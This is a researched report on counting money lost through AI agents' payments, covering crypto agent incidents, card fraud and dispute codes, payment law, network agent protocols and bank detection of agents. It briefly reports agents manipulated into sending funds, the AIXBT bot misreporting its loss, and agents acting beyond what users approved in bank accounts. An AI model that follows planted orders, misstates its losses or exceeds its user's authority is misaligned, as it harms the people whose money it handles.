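Reports also disagree about how much was returned. BeInCrypto values the tokens at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer and cites Bankr's statement that 80% of the funds had been returned, with the rest in dispute. MEXC carries a report that everything was returned to Grok's wallet in two other cryptocurrencies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* puts the value at about $200,000 and describes the funds as "later returned or converted".

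If Bankr's percentage refers to the original value, the net loss was about $34,800. But the attacker had already sold the tokens, which pushed the price down, so "everything" could mean all the proceeds and still be less than $174,000. An investigator could settle this by adding up all payments from the attacker's addresses to Grok's wallet and to Bankr until 31 October, 180 days after the loss. For now, estimates of the net loss range from zero to about $35,000.

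The loss at AIXBT, a bot that comments on crypto markets, is easier to value, though its cause is harder to explain. On 18 March 2025 its wallet sent an attacker 55.5 ETH. ETH, the currency of Ethereum, trades in such volume that selling this amount barely moves the price. Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* estimates the loss at $100,000, and the AI Incident Database's *RXBT* estimates it at $106,200.

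AIXBT's account posted that it "got baited" into sending the money. The maintainer, rxbt, disagreed, saying that a hacker had entered the bot's control panel and queued two malicious replies. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) suggested that the attacker might have used both social media posts and unauthorised access, and noted that nobody had yet published a detailed technical explanation.

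The maintainer's account is more convincing than the bot's. The bot also posted that it had lost only 30 ETH, which the ledger contradicts, and it stopped mentioning bait after the maintainer spoke. The maintainer could presumably check the server's records, though anyone who runs an agent has a reason to deny that it is easy to trick. The database still describes the episode as "alleged", and Protos doubted that AIXBT was a real AI agent.

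Most likely, then, the control panel failed and the agent followed orders that seemed to come from its operator. This is equivalent to a thief signing in as the agent's owner, which the case definition excludes. If new evidence showed that someone had tricked the agent with ordinary posts, about $106,000 would go back into the count.

### Why forensic totals rise after publication

An investigator who wants a total might prefer to start from the forensic firms' annual estimates. Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) reports that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025. This figure is a minimum because the firm counts only what reached the addresses it has identified so far. When it identifies another one, it adds that address's past income too, so the totals for past years go up.

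These revisions can be large. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the firm's figure for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. In January 2026, Chainalysis published an estimate of at least $14 billion for scams alone in 2025. It expected the total to eventually exceed $17 billion because, as quoted by BeInCrypto, its annual estimates grow by 24% on average between reports. Adding 24% to $14 billion gives $17.4 billion. Garcia (2026), in *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing*, reported the $17 billion as money that scammers had already stolen.

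The revisions also distort growth rates. The 17% growth in PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* comes from comparing the first estimate for 2025 with a 2024 figure that Chainalysis had already raised from $9.9 billion to about $12 billion. Comparing the two first estimates gives growth of 41%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* gives $13 billion for 2024, which would make the growth 8%. Comparing first estimates is fairest, but it assumes that Chainalysis finds about the same share of scam addresses in time for each report.

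The totals are minimums for money that reached illicit addresses, and not all of that money is somebody's loss. The 2025 increase in the $154 billion figure came mainly from sanctioned entities, which may have been trading with willing partners. But the totals also leave out many losses that agents caused. Treasure David, for example, asked for a gift and received too much, so a forensic firm would have little reason to label his address illicit.

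### What the figures on AI and crypto crime measure

Forensic firms also publish figures about AI, but these concern the tools that criminals use, not money lost by victims' agents. Chainalysis looks for payments between scammers and sellers of AI tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine, scams with such a link took in $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for the others. AI may have helped the scammers steal more, or large operations may be more likely to buy AI tools.

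TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, publishes an index of how far criminals have adopted AI. The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) gives the latest score as 54 out of 100, up from about 28 in 2024. The index covers scams, hacking, ransomware and drug markets, but it does not measure the money lost. Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that TRM Labs believes attackers used AI to choose targets and design the attacks in two April 2026 hacks, which netted almost $600 million. If so, both hacks would count as AI-enabled crime.

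Publications can easily lose this distinction when they repeat each other's figures. The OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, attributes $14 billion in losses to scammers' use of AI. That was Chainalysis's estimate for all crypto scams, including those that involved no AI.

### Labels for agents' wallets

A public list of wallets that agents use would make the search easier. BlockEden.xyz mentions ERC-8004, a standard for giving agents a verifiable identity and an audit trail. It lets owners register their agents on a blockchain and give a wallet address for each. Registration is voluntary, so many agents will be missing, perhaps including most of those whose owners experiment in private.

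Companies that provide wallets may have fuller lists of agents' wallets. Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, launched wallets specifically for agents in February 2026 and presumably knows which ones it has opened. Bankr's records would be less useful, because Bankr creates the same kind of wallet for people and bots.

A label would show that someone had declared a wallet to be an agent's, but not that the agent signed a particular payment, since the owner often has the key too. Some wallets can give the agent a separate key, so the ledger could show which key signed, although a person might still have a copy. Even a perfect label could not distinguish a mistake from an intended payment. Labels would be more useful for estimating the total money agents move, which is needed to judge whether their losses are large.

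### Exact amounts from an unusual group

Burns Koven (2026), testifying to the US Senate for Chainalysis, called intelligence from blockchains "foundational" for understanding fraud. Chainalysis sells such data, but the claim has some merit, because in each of the three cases above anyone can check how many tokens left the wallet and when.

Headline dollar figures are a poor guide to the losses. The highest reported values for Lobstar Wilde, Grok and AIXBT add up to about $756,000. The net loss is between about $40,000 and $75,000 if we count only the recipient's proceeds for Lobstar Wilde, subtract the range of possible refunds for Grok and count nothing for AIXBT. Almost all of the difference comes from choices about price, refunds and cause, and only the refunds are likely to be fully visible on-chain.

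The three cases are also unusual. All the agents had public accounts on X, and two of the wallets lost tokens that are little known outside crypto. Giving an agent $50,000 and telling it to have fun is quite different from letting ChatGPT buy shoes, so it would make little sense to apply a loss rate from such experiments to ordinary shoppers.

Blockchain losses are also more likely to become publicly known when the agent is famous. The recording rate, the share of true losses that some source records as involving an agent, is probably high for agents with thousands of followers and close to zero for the rest. If a firm's agent pays a $500 stablecoin invoice to a false address, the ledger will record the payment exactly, but the firm has little reason to tell anyone which payment it was.

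## What card and bank fraud records do with an agent's mistake

Outsiders can't look up individual card payments as they can blockchain transfers, but when a card payment goes wrong, the bank often records the reason with a code from a fixed list. A code for mistakes by a customer's AI agent would let anyone with access to the records count them, but the lists that Visa and Mastercard publish have no such code. The legal test behind the fraud codes also keeps most agent errors out of fraud data.

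### Two records of one bad payment

When a customer tells the card issuer that someone else made a payment, and the issuer agrees, it classes the payment as fraud and sends the card network a fraud report. Visa calls this report TC40 and Mastercard calls it SAFE, and sending it does not transfer any money. An employee or a form in the bank's app has to turn the customer's description of what happened into a fraud type code.

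Shops may receive a version of the fraud records. TabaPay's *Reported Fraud (Daily)* describes the file that the payment processor sends to its clients. The file has 16 fields for each payment, including the shop's name, the amount, the date of the payment, the date of the report and the fraud type. It has no field for what the customer wanted to buy, or for whether a person or an agent placed the order. A shop could match the file to its own order log and perhaps work out which orders came from agents, but only for its own sales.

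A chargeback does move money, and the issuer chooses the reason for it from a separate list of dispute codes. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence.

A stolen card number often leads to both a fraud report and a chargeback, so adding the two together would count many losses twice. An undelivered parcel from an honest shop may lead only to a chargeback, while a small fraud that the issuer refunds at its own expense may lead only to a fraud report. An ordinary return or a mistaken refund by a customer service agent usually creates neither record.

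### The fraud type codes

Mastercard's *Annexure 1*, part of its instructions for submitting fraud reports, lists 11 fraud types. The table matches them approximately to the Visa codes that TabaPay lists.

| Kind of fraud | Mastercard | Visa |
|---|---|---|
| Lost card | 00 | 0 |
| Stolen card | 01 | 1 |
| Card that never reached the customer | 02 | 2 |
| Account opened with false information | 03 | 3 |
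| Counterfeit card | 04 | 4, or 9 if the acquirer reports it |
| Account takeover | 05 | B |
| Card details used without the card | 06 | 6 |
| Cardholder and shop colluding | 51 | – |
| Modification of a payment order | 55 | – |
| Manipulation of the cardholder | 56 | D |
| First-party misuse, in which the customer is the one cheating | 57 | – |
| Shop that deliberately misleads the customer | – | C |
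| Fraud made possible by incorrect processing | – | A |
| Miscellaneous | – | 5 |

These codes mostly describe how a criminal got hold of a card or an account, or who deceived whom. Code 55 sounds close to what happens when an attacker plants an instruction that changes an agent's order, but *Annexure 1* gives only the code's name. An issuer could also record a case of a tricked agent under Visa's "miscellaneous", where nobody could later tell it from the other cases.

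Mastercard adds a sub-type to each report. For most codes, the sub-type records details such as whether anyone used a PIN. For code 56, it can show the kind of scam: purchase (H), romance (R), impersonation (I), investment (V) or advance fee (A). Mastercard introduced these five letters, along with code 57, on 27 October 2024, which shows that it can extend the list when a new kind of fraud becomes common. Adding a letter for deceived agents would be a similar change.

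Another field records whether the cardholder was present. The possible values are:

- present
- not present, with no reason given
- mail or fax order
- phone order
- standing order
- electronic order
- unknown

A purchase by an agent would probably be recorded as an electronic order, a category whose description still mentions the PDA, the handheld organiser that smartphones replaced. Visa describes separate identifiers for payments that agents start, but these would help count losses only if someone matched them to the fraud reports.

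### The dispute codes

TabaPay's *Visa Chargeback Reason Codes* lists Visa's reasons for a dispute in four groups. Codes starting with 10 are for fraud, 11 for authorisation problems and 12 for processing errors such as a wrong amount or a duplicate payment. Codes starting with 13 are mostly for complaints about goods and services, such as a parcel that never arrived (13.1) or an item that is defective or not as described (13.3).

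None of them fits the shoe order well. The closest is 13.3, but if the shop described the shoes as size 40 and sent size 40, they were as described. The order didn't match what the customer told the agent, and the shop never saw those instructions.

According to TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This*, Mastercard's public chargeback guide of May 2026 has no code for agents either. TinyFish, which builds web agents, adds that the networks' public dispute guides have no field for the user's instructions. Visa leaves proprietary and security details out of its public rulebook, so unpublished fields may exist.

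If the card networks had a dispute code for agents, publishing the number of disputes under it would be easy. Elavon, an acquirer, already gives chargeback figures by code for its own business in a guide for shops. In 2024, code 10.1, which covers certain payments with counterfeit cards, accounted for 2.37% of its Visa chargebacks and 1.24% of all its chargebacks.

### Authority to pay

*Scheme fraud codes*, a list that the payment company Checkout.com updated in March 2025, shows the test behind many of these codes. For example, it defines card-not-present fraud on Visa cards as the use of card details without the cardholder's "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave. Implied authority is permission that reasonably follows from it, so an assistant told to book a trip can normally pay the booking fee too. Apparent authority arises when the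 cardholder's behaviour gives others good reason to think someone may act for them, even if the cardholder privately told that person not to.

The customer added a card to the agent and approved the order, which gave the agent actual authority to pay. The test for fraud is whether the agent had permission to pay, so the payment was not fraud even if the shoes were the wrong size. If the agent had ignored an instruction, the shop would still have seen a valid card and an agent that the customer had chosen to use.

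Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes two routes by which US consumer law leads to a similar result. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. If a consumer gives an agent a card, login or other means of access to an account, the law presumes that the agent's payments are authorised, even if the agent exceeds its instructions. The consumer generally remains responsible until they tell the bank they have withdrawn permission.

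Regulation Z covers credit cards and uses the same three kinds of authority as the fraud codes. It is more generous in letting consumers dispute goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin notes that the shop usually bears the loss when such a dispute succeeds. So a customer whose agent pays $84 for the wrong shoes may have stronger legal rights with a credit card than with a debit card, though the card networks' own dispute rules can also help debit card customers.

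The law firm Goodwin considers the position between customers and banks largely settled, but FBT Gibbons, another firm, is less certain. Its *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* concludes that if an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, Regulation E may treat the purchase as authorised, but that the regulator has not addressed the question directly and banks have no clear guidance on how to classify such disputes. Two banks could therefore record the same complaint differently, and a total based on their records would partly reflect their policies.

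Businesses have less protection than consumers. State laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code govern wire transfers and commercial payment orders. If the bank follows an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. When a firm's agent wires money to a false supplier, the bank may have no loss of its own to record.

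### Visa's rules for agents

Visa has gone further and written agents into its rules. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the framework to 18 April 2026. According to FBT Gibbons, the rules require identity checks to Visa's specifications and the use of the token issued for the purpose. Goodwin adds that agent providers must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. When FBT Gibbons compared the two networks, Mastercard's product programmes mentioned agents but its public processing rules did not.

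The clause that makes the cardholder responsible matters most for counting losses. TinyFish quotes it as treating the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". This makes it hard for the customer to argue that the agent lacked authority. It also gives the issuer little reason to record the agent's role, since the dispute would end the same way if the customer had bought the shoes in person.

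The rules do improve the evidence, but it stays with the provider, and the issuer has no code for what it shows.

### Five cases

The table shows what would probably happen to five payments. The codes and the division of losses assume a US credit card. The last column uses the fraud categories published by UK Finance, the trade body for British banks.

| Case | Likely code | Who probably bears the loss | Where it would appear in public |
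|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys the wrong item within its limit | No fraud type; at most a Visa 13.3 dispute | Shop if it refunds the customer or loses the dispute, otherwise customer | Nowhere |
| Agent spends more than the user's cap | Usually no fraud type; Visa 10.4 if the customer denies the purchase | Customer, unless the agent's provider pays | Nowhere, or in remote purchase fraud if the issuer accepts the denial |
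| Agent pays a fake shop | Visa C or D, or Mastercard 56 with sub-type H; Visa 13.1 if nothing arrives | Fake shop's bank, issuer or customer | Possibly nowhere; in remote purchase fraud if the criminals reuse the card details |
| Thief takes over the agent's account | Visa B or 6, Mastercard 05 or 06 | Usually issuer | In card fraud, probably as remote purchase |
| Customer falsely blames the agent | Visa 6 or Mastercard 06 if the issuer believes it; Mastercard 57 if not | Shop or issuer if the claim succeeds, otherwise customer | In remote purchase fraud if the issuer believes it |

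**The wrong item.** Goodwin describes a harder version of the shoe case. An agent books a flight that meets all the user's conditions but leaves only one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket is useless, although the instruction, the agent's log and the payment all agree. It makes sense to count this as the agent's mistake, since any traveller would want a connection they could catch. The airline sold what the agent ordered, so it would have a good defence against a dispute.

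Whether an agent can overspend depends largely on where the user sets the limit. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which identifies agents to shops, can reject a payment that exceeds the user's limits before it goes through, according to FBT Gibbons, and then there is no loss. But if the user only told the agent to spend no more than $90 and it spends $190, the bank sees an ordinary payment. Visa's code for a wrong amount does not fit, because the shop charged the price the agent had agreed to. The customer may have a claim against the agent's provider because the agent exceeded its authority. If the provider pays, the settlement will appear in the provider's accounts and probably nowhere else.

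If an agent pays a fake shop for shoes that do not exist, and does so without asking the account holder, the payment does not fit Visa's definitions of codes C and D. Both involve someone misleading or manipulating the account holder, and here nobody did. An issuer would probably use one of these codes anyway, for lack of a better one. The payment may also be left out of the British fraud statistics. It is not clearly unauthorised fraud, because the customer's agent authorised it, and the figures for authorised fraud cover bank transfers, not card payments. The criminals might also keep the card details and use them elsewhere. Which?, a British consumer organisation, gives fake shopping sites as one source of the details used in remote purchase fraud. The bank would then record the later payments, but probably not that an agent had given the details away.

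Visa's definition of code B includes the use of a customer's digital wallet with stolen login details, which is close to what a thief does when taking over an agent's account. But the issuer may see only an online payment that the customer denies making, and choose code 6. Suresh, head of agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, explains in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that existing rules handle this kind of case fairly well: the issuer generally carries the fraud risk if the agent was properly authenticated. In Britain, the case could also be counted in the National Fraud Database of Cifas, a fraud prevention organisation. Cifas logged over 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, a record for the period, with account takeover among the main causes, according to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*.

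A customer who regrets a purchase can falsely claim that the agent acted on its own. To fight a dispute under Visa's code 10.4, which covers fraud without the card present, a shop needs evidence that the cardholder took part. Valitor, an acquirer, suggests providing the customer's name, address and email, and any messages between the customer and the shop. But an agent would enter the same name and address whether or not it was following instructions, so those details can't show whether the customer asked for the purchase. Suresh similarly argues that the shop can't challenge the customer's claim without a record that ties the purchase to an instruction.

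The first three cases are agent-caused losses under the case definition used here. The other two, an account theft and a lie by the customer, are not, but they are the most likely to end up in the fraud statistics. If fraud totals rose because thieves had started to target agents' accounts, someone could easily misread the rise as agents making more mistakes.

Fraud and dispute totals probably also include some real agent mistakes under false descriptions, but nobody can tell how many from the codes. A customer who admits that the agent had permission may get nothing back, while one who claims not to recognise the payment may get a full refund. Goodwin warns that customers also have an incentive to present a choice they dislike as the shop's failure to deliver what it agreed to.

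### What the banks publish

Issuers, networks, acquirers and sometimes shops hold the individual fraud reports, while the public sees only totals. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts all payment fraud in 2025 at £1.28 billion, up 4%, and the number of cases at 4.06 million, up 11%. UK Finance compiles these figures from its members' reports and says it may revise them later.

The report divides fraud into unauthorised payments, which the account holder did not approve, and authorised push payments, which are bank transfers that criminals trick people into making. An agent's honest mistake fits neither category. The report mentions AI agents as a tool for AI-enabled fraud. In a foreword, two fraud-detection companies, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, predict that agentic AI will make criminals more effective.

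Fraud records use broad categories. In a press release, UK Finance (2026) reported losses of £423.5 million from remote purchase fraud, in which criminals use stolen card details online. There were 3.2 million cases, with an average loss of about £132. This was 71% of all fraud losses on British cards, which came to £594.9 million according to Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026). The remote purchase figure includes fraud involving stolen passwords, data breaches and fake shops. It may also include losses from agents' accounts, but the release gives no way to separate them.

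UK Finance counts fraud cases by card or account, so a person with two defrauded cards counts as two cases. The losses it reports are gross, so they include money that banks later recover. They also differ from what victims lose, because most of the loss falls on banks and shops. UK Finance reported in 2025 that customers get a full refund in more than 98% of unauthorised fraud cases.

The latest figures came out in November 2026 and cover January to June. Criminals stole £659.5 million, 8% more than a year earlier, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance: fraud losses reach GBP 660 mln*. Unauthorised losses fell 2% to £343.5 million, and remote purchase losses, which are part of that figure, fell 10% after campaigns that warned customers not to share passcodes. Authorised push payment losses rose 22% to £316 million. Victims got back £205.7 million of that, leaving them with £110.3 million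 in losses.

The newest British figures cover a period that ended two days before Visa announced live agent purchases in Europe, so they contain almost no information about registered agents. A full year of data on those agents won't be available until at least the second half of 2027.

Agents can also pay by bank transfer, where a loss caused by tricking an agent is more likely to enter the statistics. If criminals get a user's agent to transfer money for a product that does not exist, the bank would probably call it a purchase scam. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m* puts losses to purchase scams at £66 million in the first half of 2026, up 24%. The definition refers to tricking the victim, so a bank might hesitate to use this category if only the agent was tricked, but the payment would look the same.

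A separate British series covers payments that outside firms start from a customer's bank account, one of the more likely routes for agents. Open Banking (2026) reports an average loss of £676 per fraud case in the first quarter of 2026. Its account of the causes is based on what it calls anecdotal feedback from banks, which still see social engineering (manipulating people) as the main cause. If banks began to see many tricked agents, they might mention them in such feedback before the cases appeared in any statistic. That would be a useful early sign, but it would not show how much money was lost.

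### American Express's promise to cover agents' errors

One company, American Express, has made agent error a separate category. In April 2026 it announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which will cover such errors if the agent is registered, the customer authorised it to buy, and it sent American Express an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. Kiplinger describes American Express as the only credit card provider with such protection. The announcement said both the cover and its terms would come later.

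Luke Gebb, the executive in charge of the project, used another shoe purchase to explain the idea to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). The customer asks for green shoes, the agent buys a red pair that the shop will not take back, and American Express credits the customer. Neither the customer nor the shop has made an error, and Gebb said the industry had not yet worked out how to deal with this situation.

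The cover would produce unusually good records. American Express acts as issuer, network and acquirer, so it already has the records that three separate parties would hold in a typical Visa or Mastercard payment. Its system for agents adds an identity number for the agent and the customer's request, and shops can choose to share the contents of the basket. With all of these, an employee would lack only the agent's own log, and could see the mistake by comparing "green" in the request with "red" in the basket, without asking anyone.

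To pay a claim, American Express would have to decide that the agent was at fault, and it would know the amount. It could then count agents' errors by adding up the claims. Since the company also knows how many purchases registered agents make, it could calculate an error rate, which would be more useful than a total while the number of purchases is growing fast. It could also sort the claims by type. The Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* lists the wrong item, the wrong size or colour, and the wrong merchant as possible errors.

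Such a count would still be incomplete. Customers who return the shoes would have nothing to claim, and those who let an unregistered agent use their login would not be covered. It is unclear from the announcement whether "error" includes a purchase by an agent that a criminal has tricked. Some losses may also stay with shops. Gebb said American Express would back both the customer and the merchant, but Suresh argues that the commitment does not settle what merchants have to absorb. Claims could also rise as more customers learn about the cover, even if agents made no more mistakes than before.

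For now there may be little to count. Gebb told Fortune (2026) in April that there had probably been as many press releases about agent purchases as actual purchases. American Express has not promised to publish the number of claims, and it would have a reason not to if the number were embarrassing.

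## Whether the payment record shows that an agent was involved

American Express will know when an agent made a purchase it has to cover, because its cover for agent purchases applies only to registered agents. Other issuers depend on signals from the agent, the shop or the card network. An agent that signs in as the customer produces no such signals. A registered agent produces several, but some reach only the shop and not the issuer.

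### Signed requests to the shop

A browser or an agent opens a web page by sending the shop's server a request. Any program can claim in its request to be a particular company's agent, so the claim alone is weak evidence. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent therefore signs the request with a private key, as it would sign a blockchain transfer. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the shop then rebuilds the signed text from parts of the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. The check fails if someone altered those parts or signed with another key.

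A criminal could also copy a genuine request and send it again. To prevent this, Mastercard's guide *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* tells shops to reject any request that repeats a nonce, a value meant to be used once. The agent can add a signed token that identifies the customer so that the shop can, for example, apply a loyalty discount. Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework* uses the same internet standard for signatures as Visa does.

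The signature is part of the agent's visit to the website, so it reaches the shop or a company such as Cloudflare that handles the shop's web traffic. The payment message that the shop later sends to its bank doesn't include the signature, so the issuer doesn't see it. If the customer disputes the payment three months later, the shop can show that a registered agent placed the order only if it had installed the signature check and saved the result.

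### Agent tokens and the agent flag

An agent token travels with the payment, and the network recognises the token because the network created it. Mastercard tells shops that without a token, issuers cannot identify a payment as an agent's. After live purchases in Latin America and the Caribbean, Mastercard said that the participants in the payment flow could see that an AI agent had made the purchases.

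An agent flag, a field in the authorisation message (the request for approval that the issuer receives), would show directly whether an agent was involved. Visa (2026) announced changes to its tokens in June. According to TechNode Global, these changes add data on who started a payment, including when it was an AI agent.

The issuer's staff may still not see that data. Many issuers use an outside processor, which reads the network's messages and passes on selected fields. One such processor, Marqeta, publishes the changes it makes for each network update. Its *Card Network Certifications* covers the changes for January and April 2026, and its *Upcoming release announcements* covers those for October. Neither mentions an agent flag, though the October changes include a new field for hotel checkout dates. Visa's April update also added fields that Marqeta does not describe, which could include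 an agent flag.

Marqeta also does not pass on everything it receives. In January, when Mastercard began sending more detailed reasons for blocking certain payments, Marqeta updated its systems to read them but did not show them to its clients. It could also receive an agent flag without showing it to clients.

The published fraud report formats have no separate field for any of these signals. But a network that created the agent token could match it to a later fraud report on the same payment. This would require no new form and would count the reported fraud on registered agents' payments. Visa and Mastercard do not appear to have published such a count.

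| Signal | Shop | Network | Issuer | Fraud report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | Sees it if it checks signatures | Does not get it with the payment | Does not see it | Absent; the shop could match its own orders |
| Agent token | Receives it at checkout | Sees it | Can see it if the processor passes it on | No published field; the network could match it |
| Agent flag | Depends on the network | Sees it | Can see it if the processor passes it on | No published field; the network could match it |
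| Customer's own login or saved card | Sees the customer | Sees an ordinary payment | Sees an ordinary payment | Absent, with nothing to match |

A flag in the payment record, like a label on a blockchain wallet, cannot show that the agent made a mistake. Mastercard and Google are developing a fuller record, called Verifiable Intent, which links the customer's identity, the instructions to the agent and the outcome of the transaction. The shop and the issuer each see only the parts they need. In April, Mastercard also introduced fields for itemised receipts. With both, an issuer might be able to see, for example, that the customer asked for a size 42 but the receipt lists a size 40. However, Verifiable Intent is still at version 0.1, according to Mastercard's guide.

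### Agents that look like the customer

Mastercard's guide tells shops that agents cannot pay with a card the customer has saved, even after they log in to the customer's account. A shop can enforce this rule only against agents it recognises. The guide notes that agents can use the normal login and that, without agent recognition, their activity blends in with people's. Some agents read a page through its accessibility tree, a list of buttons and text boxes that browsers provide for screen readers, and then press "Place Order", so the shop's server receives the right password and a normal order.

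The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk managers at British online retailers and concluded that merchants believe agents already buy on their sites. They are probably right, but the survey did not measure agents' purchases.

Banks have the same problem. In October 2026, Axios reported that major US banks had found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. The reporter, Madison Mills, told CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms. She also described evidence of agents doing things their users had not approved, such as calling the bank with a complaint, but said that the agents mostly followed their users' instructions and were not draining accounts. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank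 accounts* also notes that the reports do not establish any financial losses.

The evidence for unapproved actions comes largely from unnamed people at the banks, according to Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*. These people may have found it hard to judge whether an action was approved. According to Mother Jones, one senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell one agent from another, and to tell whether an agent is acting for the customer or has gone rogue. A bank that sees a $500 transfer does not know whether the customer asked for $50. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that most of the activity was customers sharing their logins, which might break a bank's terms but was not a cyberattack.

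In response, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America restricted automated access, and many banks give certain AI tools read-only access to account data. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let in "just any outside agents". Morgan Stanley told CBS News it had seen no unauthorised agent activity on its platforms. Banks are also preparing to shut down accounts quickly after unwanted access and then restore them, according to TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*.

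The same article quotes Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, who expects a daily report on how often the company blocks an agent. This may be the closest thing to a regular count of unregistered agents at any bank, but it would be a poor measure of losses. A blocked agent cannot move money, and one that tries ten times may count as ten agents. The number would also rise if Schwab got better at recognising agents.

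### Estimating how many agents are hidden

A bank or a network can also give each payment a score that estimates from behaviour how likely an agent is to have made it. But when agents are rare, even a good score flags more payments by people than by agents. Suppose, for illustration, that agents make 10,000 of 1,000,000 payments, and a score flags 90% of the payments by agents and 1% of those by people. It would flag 9,000 payments by agents and 9,900 by people.

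Someone who knew the error rates could still estimate the total. The score flags 1.89% of all payments. Subtracting the 1% false alarm rate leaves 0.89%, and dividing that by 0.89, the gap between the 90% detection rate and the 1% false alarm rate, gives the true share of 1%. This corrects the number of agent payments but doesn't identify them. It also requires a test set in which the maker of each payment is known. If the agents in that set are mainly registered ones, the score may detect far fewer than 90% of agents that use a customer's browser, which would make the estimate too low.

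A less technical method would be for the issuer to add a question about AI agents to the form customers use to dispute a payment. Some customers would not answer truthfully, because the issuer may refuse to refund a payment made by an agent they chose to use. The answers would probably be more useful if the issuer instead surveyed a random sample of customers after their disputes were settled and promised not to reopen the cases.

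### Why flagged payments may look too safe

A loss rate is the money lost divided by the money paid. For agents, the easiest rate to calculate would use only payments with an agent token or flag. The agents making those payments tend to be better controlled. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, still requires a security check for every purchase. American Express's system lets customers set conditions such as a maximum price of $300, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. Some early payments are also tests. Visa's Agentic Ready programme lets banks try out agent payments in controlled conditions with live cards and real shops.

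The invented figures below show how large the error could be. Registered agents lose 50 cents per $1,000 they spend, and unregistered agents lose $2.

| Invented figures | Registered agents | Unregistered agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, year 1 | $100 million | $300 million | $400 million |
| Losses, year 1 | $50,000 | $600,000 | $650,000 |
| Payments, year 2 | $300 million | $100 million | $400 million |
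| Losses, year 2 | $150,000 | $200,000 | $350,000 |

In year 1, a researcher who sees only registered agents finds a loss rate of 0.05%. Applying that rate to all $400 million gives an estimate of $200,000, less than a third of the true loss. In year 2, many users switch to registered agents. Flagged losses triple, which could look alarming, even though total losses fall by 46%.

The bias could also go the other way. Someone who lets an agent use their browser may watch every step, whereas a registered agent may eventually shop for weeks without supervision. Customers may also be more likely to report a loss if the agent's provider or the issuer has promised to cover it. No public data seem to settle which group loses more per dollar, so it is safest to label a rate for registered agents as such and not apply it to other agents.

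### The banks' proposal to disclose agents

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. According to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*, the banks planned to discuss with policymakers a requirement to disclose when an AI agent is involved in a transaction. InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) adds that the disclosure should cover whom the agent acts for and how it decides, including any sponsored options. The paper's principles are voluntary and have no timetable. The banks plan a second paper on how to apply them.

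PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the banks also want a record of the customer's instruction, the authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after payment. This would be more useful for counting losses than disclosure alone. The banks argue that liability should reflect where a risk or an error entered the transaction, so someone would have to work out in each dispute whether the agent, the shop or the customer was at fault. If anyone added up those decisions, they would have close to a count of agent-caused losses, at least for payments that customers dispute.

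Banks have an interest in this because clearer liability could move costs from them to AI companies. But people outside the group raise similar questions. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, asks whether a central body should require agents to have an identity, much as banks must check who their customers are. American Banker's opinion piece *Banks need to be at the table* compares agent payments with early online shopping, when the industry enabled card payments before it had good ways to prevent fraud, at a cost of billions.

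One objection is privacy. An instruction to an agent can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a surprise gift, and a bank that stored every instruction would know far more about its customers than it does now. The banks propose that each company should get only the data it needs and ask for consent before using it for anything else. The privacy objection is stronger against the full record than against a flag, which reveals only that an agent paid. A network could publish totals from flags alone, and investigators could ask for the instructions only in disputed cases.

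Disclosure would also cost money, because shops, acquirers, processors and issuers would all have to handle the new data. InfoCom notes that competing systems raise the cost of connecting them. Some of this work is already under way. Networks send out changes four times a year anyway, and Mastercard says its method of recognising agents requires no new code from shops. Electronic Payments International reports that Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International have proposed shared principles for identifying agents, but that each would keep its own checks. One network could therefore count a payment as an agent's when another would not.

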